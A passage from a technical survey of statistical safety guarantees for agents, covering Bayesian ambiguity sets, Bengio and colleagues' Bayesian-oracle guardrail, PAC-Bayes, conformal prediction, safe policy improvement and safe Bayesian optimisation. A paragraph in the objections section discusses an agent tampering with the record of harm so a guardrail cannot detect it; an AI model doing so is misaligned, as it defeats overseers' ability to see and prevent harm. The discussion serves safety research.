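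### How much return the smaller sets save

Later methods refine the same idea. Behzadian and colleagues keep the credible region but make it narrow in the directions that affect the return. Lobo and colleagues replace the explicit set with a low quantile of the next state's average value at each step, as in the quantile equation for Bayesian-risk MDPs, and set the quantile level to δ/S. They prove that with plenty of data, a credible region is wider in some direction than the set their method implicitly uses. At the 95% level, their formula makes it at least 1.9 times as wide with five states and at least 5 times as wide with fifty.

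Lobo and colleagues compared the methods at δ = 5% on three kinds of problem: swimming up a river, managing stock and controlling pests. The table gives the return that each policy exceeded in 95% of the test models.

| Method | River | Stock | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0.0 | −9,127 |
| Credible region | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
| Reshaped credible region | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
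| Quantile at each step | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |

Most of the improvement in all three problems comes from replacing the Hoeffding set with a credible region. In the river problem, the differences among the Bayesian methods are within the margin of error. In the full comparison, another risk-averse method beat the quantile method on the stock problem, scoring 460.6.

The test models came from the same posterior as the models used for planning, so these figures measure the benefit of the Bayesian sets only when the prior is right. The Hoeffding set protects against a wrong prior, a case these tests don't cover.

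Experiments with RSVF also checked how often the limits failed when the true model was drawn from the prior. A longer version of Russel and Petrik's paper reports that in a one-step problem at the 95% level, the limits from Hoeffding sets and credible regions never failed, while RSVF's failed 5% of the time, exactly the permitted rate. In the full MDPs, no robust method's limit ever failed, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. An earlier version, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), attributes this partly to rectangularity and to dividing the permitted risk among all the states. Even so, RSVF's limits were almost twice as tight as those from credible regions in an invasive-species control problem.

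### A guardrail that consults cautious theories

The methods described so far guarantee a policy's return over a whole run. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it and rejects the action if the probability of harm might be too high. The guardrail uses a list of theories, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm.

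In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), Bengio motivated the approach with a robot in front of two doors. Under one theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot acts on one chosen at random, as in posterior sampling, there is a 25% chance that people die. If it considers both theories, it goes right and avoids that risk.

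The simple rule in the talk was to reject an action if its average probability of harm under the posterior exceeds a threshold. That is reasonable if the posterior is right, but the average can be low when the correct theory is in the minority. Suppose a thousand equally credible experts assess an action, and the one who is right predicts certain harm while the rest predict none. The average probability of harm is only 0.1%. Using the highest estimate would account for the correct theory, but it would also let a single far-fetched theory block an action. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a cautious theory that is still plausible.

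### Independent observations

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.) and that the true theory has positive prior weight. Let w(τ) be the posterior weight of a theory τ, and h(τ) the probability of harm from the proposed action under τ. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the highest product w(τ)h(τ) and uses h(τ̃) as its limit.

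With enough data, the true theory τ∗ eventually has the highest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on,

> w(τ∗) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ∗) h(τ∗).

The first inequality holds because τ∗ has the highest weight, and the second because τ̃ has the highest product. Dividing by w(τ∗) shows that h(τ̃) is at least the true probability of harm.

The theorem doesn't show how much data is enough. Suppose a designer considers only two failure rates, 0.1% with a prior weight of 99.9% and 1% with a prior weight of 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, the true theory typically becomes the more probable one after about 490 trials. The limit may become valid somewhat sooner, because the product favours theories that predict harm. But after 100 trials without a failure, the guardrail still picks the 0.1% theory and underestimates the risk tenfold.

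The proof also relies on the true theory already being the most probable one. Once it is, the guardrail could get the exact probability of harm from that theory's estimate. The cautious choice is useful mainly before then, when the theorem doesn't yet apply.

### When the agent's actions affect the data

An agent's observations depend on its own actions, so they are not independent draws, and the true theory may never become the most probable one. The second result therefore keeps every theory whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. The guardrail's limit is the highest probability of harm under any of these theories.

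If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this limit is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time. The proof uses the fact behind Liu and Li's result on prior sensitivity, that when the true theory generates the data, the average of 1 divided by that theory's posterior weight doesn't rise. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit. Such a price has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, so the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight. Until it does, the theory stays in the set.

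In the example with two failure rates, protecting against a true rate of 1% with 95% probability requires α to be just under 0.00005. After 100 clean trials, the weight of the 1% theory has fallen to 0.0004, but the theory is still in the set. The guardrail's limit is therefore 1%, while a 95% limit from the posterior would be 0.1%. The theory leaves the set after about 330 clean trials, and a system with a 1% failure rate has less than a 4% chance of completing that many without a failure. The guardrail is about as cautious here as a method with no prior, since a distribution-free limit falls below 1% after 299 clean trials.

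This guarantee doesn't fit neatly into either category. The probability refers to the data in the true environment, not to an average over the prior, so the limit can't fail for a whole group of rare environments as the Bayesian limit did. But the designer must give the true theory positive weight and must know a lower bound on that weight to set α. The bound on regret that divides by β(μ) depends on the prior in the same way. If the true theory's weight is one in a million, α has to be below one in twenty million, and the set may then include a great many alarming theories. (PAC-Bayes and conformal methods also use a prior, but remain valid if it is wrong.)

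Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler limit, equal to the highest value of w(τ)h(τ) divided by the product of δ and the true theory's prior weight. After 100 clean trials in the same example, this limit is about 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

The paper's experiment tests the guardrails on a bandit with ten machines. Each machine has ten known features that are either present or absent, and a hidden vector of ten bits determines which features add to the reward. The prior gives equal weight to all 1,024 possible vectors. The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best machine. The agent favours machines with high expected rewards, which increases the risk of an explosion.

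Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 rounds for each guardrail and each of several thresholds for acceptable risk. One guardrail knew the hidden vector, one used the average probability of harm under the posterior, and the others used the two cautious rules.

With α close to 0, the second cautious rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. The first rule, whose assumption of independent data was false here, was about as cautious as the second with a low α.

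The cautious rules had no clear advantage over the posterior average, which is unsurprising because the researchers drew the hidden vector from the agent's own prior. The posterior's probabilities of harm were therefore right on average. A harder test would use a prior that gives the true vector much less weight than it deserves, since the posterior average can then miss the danger.

For a 95% guarantee in this bandit, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With larger values, the limit still covered the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem guarantees. But as in the example of the 100 trials, coverage was good on average despite failures in the cases that mattered most. The successes came mostly from actions that weren't very dangerous, and for actions with a true probability of harm of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

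The threshold also applies to each action separately. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 93%. A guardrail that approves a long series of actions therefore needs a much lower threshold than the total risk the designer will accept.

### Objections and replies

A guardrail can block a harmless action forever if a theory wrongly predicts that the action causes disaster but is right about everything else. If the guardrail always rejects the action, no observation will ever count against the theory, as with a dogmatic prior. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter. This would help with the actions the mentor takes, but less in situations nobody has encountered.

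A second difficulty is that the true theory may not be among those considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with positive weight are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The evidence for one over the other then follows a random walk, and each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. If one theory predicts harm and the other doesn't, the guardrail's decision can keep changing. The paper's appendix uses a similar example to make precise Demski's worry about endlessly swinging beliefs.

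In the i.i.d. case, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the observations best, even if all of them are false. This helps only partly, because a theory can predict observations well and still be wrong about harm, especially if harm rarely appears in the data. The existing theorems about the guardrail need complete theories, but Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are partial in a similar way.

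Another problem arises if the agent can tamper with the record of harm. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when the system records it make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data can't tell them apart. If the recording fails, the data will favour the theory about the record. An audience member at Bengio's talk had doubted a related worry, arguing that an agent that learns what people want from their feedback has no reason to seize control of its only source of evidence. Bengio answered that even a Bayesian agent could settle on the wrong hypothesis. The later paper proposes keeping α low enough that both theories stay in the set while the recording works. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt, but there is no such assurance after a successful one.

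The theorems also assume exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for a rich set of theories. Standard sampling methods move through the space of theories in small random steps and can get stuck near one good explanation and miss others. Bengio's group trains neural networks to predict where the missing explanations are. Even with samples found this way, finding the theories that belong in the cautious set is harder than estimating the posterior, and missing one dangerous theory can make the limit too low.

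An agent that looks for highly rewarding actions may also find the ones whose danger the network underestimates, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors. Without a correction, the 95% in the theorem applies only to an ideal guardrail, not to the network that replaces it.

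## Can a guarantee use the prior without depending on its accuracy?

In the earlier failure-rate example, a prior made the safety limit ten times tighter, but the limit almost always failed where the prior was wrong. A designer can avoid this by using the prior only to choose a policy or shape a prediction, and relying on data to certify the result. A bad prior then loosens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. These methods still make assumptions about where the data come from, which an agent can easily violate by acting on its environment.

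### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer has a set of policies and N training environments, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The prior P₀ is a distribution over policies, not environments, and the designer fixes it before seeing any training environment. After testing the policies, the designer picks a new distribution P over them, and the deployed system draws its policy from P. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply the following bound to robot controllers. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P at once,

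> average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( [D(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)] / (2N) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖P₀) measures how far the designer moved from the prior after seeing the data. The logarithmic term grows with the confidence required of the guarantee. Both terms matter less as N grows. If the designer settles on a single policy, the divergence is log(1/w), where w is that policy's prior weight.

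A simpler version of the bound shows why the prior doesn't have to be accurate. For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true cost exceeds the training cost by more than t with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Now allow each policy an error probability of δ times its prior weight. The weights sum to 1, so the probability that any of the bounds fails is at most δ. Solving for t gives

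> t = √( [log(1/w) + log(1/δ)] / (2N) ),

which is almost the same margin. The prior only divides up the permitted risk of error, and any division is valid if the designer makes it before seeing the data.

The table shows the margin that the full bound adds to the training cost at δ = 1% when the designer ends up with one policy.

| Prior weight of the chosen policy | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
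|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.204 | 0.069 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.026 |
| 1 in a million | 0.327 | 0.106 | 0.034 |

With 1,000 environments and a training cost of 0.08, the guaranteed cost is 0.149 under the good prior and 0.186 under the very bad one. This bound depends on the weight only through its logarithm, whereas the earlier bound on regret in a single true environment divides by the weight. If the weight is zero, the divergence is infinite, and the bound is still true but gives no information.

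Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. They gave 50 simple controllers equal prior weight and set δ to 1%. They report a tighter version of the bound, which helps most when costs are low.

| Training environments | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit on the collision rate | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
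| Estimated true collision rate | 8.7% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

A neural network trained on 2,000 objects to control a robot arm had a guaranteed grasp success rate of 70.6%, and it succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty for moving away from the prior succeeded on about 78%, so the penalty also improved performance here. A drone trained in 1,000 simulated environments had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% and completed 18 of 20 real flights. The theorem covers only environments from the training distribution, so the real flights also tested how realistic the simulator was.

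The method can allow for a change in the distribution, but the designer has to supply a bound on its size, just as someone has to supply the sets of priors considered earlier. In one test, Majumdar and colleagues allowed the deployment distribution to differ from the training distribution by a divergence of up to about 0.08. With 5,000 training environments, this raised the guaranteed maximum collision rate from 7.0% to 19.7%, although the rate in the harder environments they tried was about 8%.

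### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into sets of outcomes that contain the truth with a stated probability. The standard version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Fit a model to part of the data, and define a score for how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction.
2. Compute the scores of n other cases, called the calibration set.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.
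4. For a new case, predict the set of all outcomes whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and δ = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument doesn't require the model to be right. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the set has to include every outcome.

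A Bayesian model can supply the scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version that ranks outcomes by posterior density, so the outcomes most likely under the model enter the set first. The coverage holds even if the model is wrong, and under some technical conditions no other sets with the same coverage have a lower Bayes risk.

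Suppose a model's predictions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, but its errors really have a standard deviation of 3. Its 90% intervals extend 1.64 to either side of the prediction and contain the true value only 42% of the time. Calibration widens them to about 4.9 on either side, which restores 90% coverage. A better model, whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, could keep the narrow intervals.

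Split conformal prediction sets some data aside for calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both fitting and calibration, but it has to refit the model for every possible outcome of the new case. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) avoids the refitting by reweighting samples from the existing posterior. It also remarks that Bayesian models suit the conformal method well, which is somewhat counter-intuitive.

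### A Bayesian reading of the conformal rule

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. With 99 calibration cases, about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold that is too low, so that true coverage is below 90%. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derive the conformal rule from a Bayesian argument that shows this variation.

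Their argument works with losses, such as 1 if the prediction set misses the truth and 0 if it doesn't. The n calibration losses, sorted from lowest to highest, divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 gaps. Nobody knows how much probability lies in each gap. But if the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, every way of dividing the total probability among the gaps is equally likely, whatever that distribution is. Snell and Griffiths then assume the worst within each gap, which is that every loss there equals the gap's upper end. If no loss can exceed B, the expected loss is at most

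> L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the sorted losses and the U's are the unknown gap probabilities. Each U averages 1/(n + 1). Choosing the threshold so that the average of L⁺ is at most δ gives the ordinary conformal rule.

A more cautious designer can require L⁺ to be at most δ with 95% probability. With 99 calibration cases and δ = 10%, the threshold is then the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

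In a simulation with ten calibration cases and a target loss of 0.4, the ordinary rule's expected loss exceeded the target for 20.9% of 10,000 calibration sets, and the stricter rule's did for 0.1%. In an image-labelling task with 1,000 calibration cases, the figures were 43.8% and 5.1%, and the stricter rule increased the average number of labels per set only from 2.93 to 3.04. A method based on Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded the target but needed an average of 3.57 labels per set. The ordinary rule still met its guarantee in both tests, because the guarantee limits only the average loss across calibration sets.

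Snell and Griffiths present their bound as valid for any prior consistent with the calibration data. But their argument relies on the gap probabilities keeping the same distribution after the analyst has seen the losses. A strong prior would change that distribution. For example, an analyst who was certain of the loss distribution could calculate the probability in each gap exactly.

### Testing a new policy on old data

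Conformal prediction gives guarantees about forecasts, but a designer replacing a policy needs a guarantee about the new policy's return. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) give an algorithm that lets the user set a minimum acceptable return and a permitted risk δ. The probability that the algorithm proposes a policy with a return below that minimum is at most δ.

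The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to search for one promising candidate. It then uses the rest to compute a lower limit on the candidate's expected return, and proposes the candidate only if this limit is above the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The search could use any method, including a Bayesian model with a doubtful prior, because a poor candidate will usually fail the test. But the search must not use the test data. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and accepted either one that passed, the risk of a false pass could be as high as 2δ, and a real search considers far more than two.

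The recorded episodes come from the old policy, so the test has to correct for the new policy's different choices. It multiplies the return of each episode by

> probability of the episode's actions under the new policy / their probability under the old policy.

This method, called importance weighting, gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. Suppose the old policy plays an unknown machine in 10% of rounds and the new one plays it in half of them. Each recorded pull of that machine multiplies the episode's weight by five. After ten such pulls in a row, the weight is nearly ten million, so one rare episode can dominate the average.

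Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) measured the problem in a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, returns lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The highest in 100,000 episodes was about 316, and the average was 0.191. From these episodes, the researchers calculated 95% lower limits on the new policy's return with four inequalities:

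| Inequality | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Their own | 0.154 |

Their inequality caps each weighted return, here at about 100. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower limit stays valid, and it no longer depends on the largest possible weighted return. They use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap.

Even so, 100,000 episodes is a lot for a 20-step task. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that such exact limits need too much data for settings where data are scarce, as in robotics. Thomas and colleagues also offer approximate limits, one based on a t-test and another on the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the average might vary. Both usually give tighter limits, but their error rates can exceed δ. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a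 bootstrap limit and replaces the current driving policy only if the new policy's limit is higher than the current policy's estimated performance. In the 2015 paper's terms, such an algorithm would be "semi-safe".

The risk also grows if the designer repeats the procedure. The original paper put the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so no longer guarantees anything.

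### What "distribution-free" still assumes

All three methods are distribution-free, meaning they work for any distribution the data might come from. They still need the data to be independent or at least exchangeable, and deployment has to resemble the conditions in which the designer collected the data. Thomas and colleagues give online advertising as a case where deployment conditions differ. Users' behaviour keeps changing, so companies often retrain their advertising policies every day.

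The guarantees also hold only on average over cases. Suppose a route planner predicts travel times, and 92% of the calibration trips use a main road and 8% use a mountain road. Its 90% prediction intervals could contain the actual travel time for almost every trip on the main road but miss it for every trip on the mountain road.

Now suppose the model underestimates travel times on the mountain road. A planner that picks the route with the shortest predicted time will start to prefer the mountain road, and the coverage of its intervals will fall from 90% to zero. The planner's own choices break the exchangeability between the calibration trips and the new ones, even though the roads and the model haven't changed. As in the optimizer's curse, those choices also move the planner towards the cases with the worst errors. Recalibrating on the new trips would restore the coverage, but only after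 the intervals had failed many times.

Importance weighting corrects for a change in the agent's actions, but only if the old policy sometimes took the new policy's actions. If the old policy never tried the unknown machine, reweighting its records can't reveal what that machine pays. The estimate is then too low, so the test remains safe, but a policy that depends on the machine will hardly ever pass it.

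A PAC-Bayes bound accounts for what a policy does within each environment, because the designer runs the whole policy in each one. The bound doesn't cover a deployed robot that affects which environments come next, for instance if people rearrange a warehouse around it.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Some systems have to collect their own data without ever making a serious mistake. For example, an engineer might tune a controller on a real machine, where a bad setting could damage the machine. Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting while trying only those whose performance should stay above a threshold h. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, dates from 2015.

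SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions. After each noisy trial, the posterior gives a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for the performance of each setting x. The algorithm starts from a setting known to be safe. To determine which other settings are safe, it uses m(x) − b·s(x) as a lower bound on performance, together with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast performance can change.

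The safety guarantee holds for each fixed function with probability at least 1 − δ if b is large enough. It is not an average over functions drawn from the prior. The required b depends on the noise, the trials so far and an upper bound B on the function's RKHS norm. Loosely speaking, this norm measures how rough the function is by the standards of the chosen prior.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of skipped this calculation and set b to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They also argue that doing the calculation properly doesn't solve the problem, because users have no way to find B. There are many formulas for the norm, but none turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Numerical methods give lower bounds on the norm, but safety requires an upper bound.

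The researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions whose true norm was 10. The permitted risk was 1% in the versions that calculated b. Performance is on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible setting.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, b = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
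| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below 1%, but on one function more than one run in eight was unsafe. This matters to an engineer with a single machine, whose risk may be far above the average. Guessing high isn't a good solution either, since at B = 20 most runs never started. Even with the correct norm, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function had violations when the prior assumed that performance varied four times more slowly across settings than it did.

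Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, short for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation", which takes the prior out of the safety check. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a performance of y at setting x, it counts another setting x′ as safe if

> y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall by more than L per unit of distance, so the performance at x′ must be above the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 5, a measurement of 8, noise of at most 0.5 and L = 2, every setting within a distance of 1.25 is safe. If L and E are right, these settings are certain to be safe, not just very likely to be. This rule is a simple robust method whose uncertainty set contains every function with a slope of at most L.

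The engineer now uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. A bad prior can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, so the engineer is free to adjust b during the search.

LoSBO still depends on prior knowledge. In the experiments, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which no user could do. An engineer can't simply estimate L from trials, because those trials would already have to be safe. A shorter paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. That is more realistic than finding an RKHS norm, but the guarantee fails if L is too low. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best safe setting, although it did well in the tests.

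### Traps and outside help

SafeOpt and LoSBO both need a setting that is known to be safe before the first trial. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a simple example why some such knowledge is necessary. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 in every round, but taking action *b* even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps *a* and *b*. The agent must choose its first action before it has any data. If it chooses *a* with probability *q*, it loses everything with probability 1 − *q* in the first environment and with probability *q* in the second. It therefore loses at least half of the possible reward on average in at least one environment, however many rounds there are.

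The trap version of the two-machine example has the same problem. The lowest worst-case regret is 2.4 over ten rounds and 0.24n over n rounds, so the average regret per round stays at 0.24 no matter how many rounds are played. In a bandit without traps, that average can shrink as the number of rounds grows.

Kosoy notes that the usual assumptions, that the agent can restart or that the environment has no traps, are unacceptable in surgery or on a spacecraft. Much of what people know about the dangers is intuitive and hard to formalise as a prior, so Kosoy instead lets the agent hand over individual decisions to an adviser.

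The adviser only has to never enter a trap and, in every state, have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. It could be choosing almost at random among the safe actions, so an agent that always delegated might earn little.

The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling in which each hypothesis describes both an environment and how the adviser would behave in it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates and learns from what the adviser does. Like the Bayesian oracle, the agent also drops hypotheses whose posterior weight becomes very low, so that it doesn't delegate forever because of a far-fetched one.

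For a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the bound on total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the regret bound is 1,000 times higher and the agent makes about ten times as many requests for help. As the horizon grows, the loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent needs help both shrink towards zero.

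With N hypotheses, the guarantee holds for each one, not just on average over the prior, although the regret bound grows roughly as N to the power 1.5. The guarantee requires that one of the hypotheses is true and that the adviser is as safe as the theorem assumes. The designer must already have reason to believe the adviser is that safe, because testing it near a real trap would be as risky as testing the agent.
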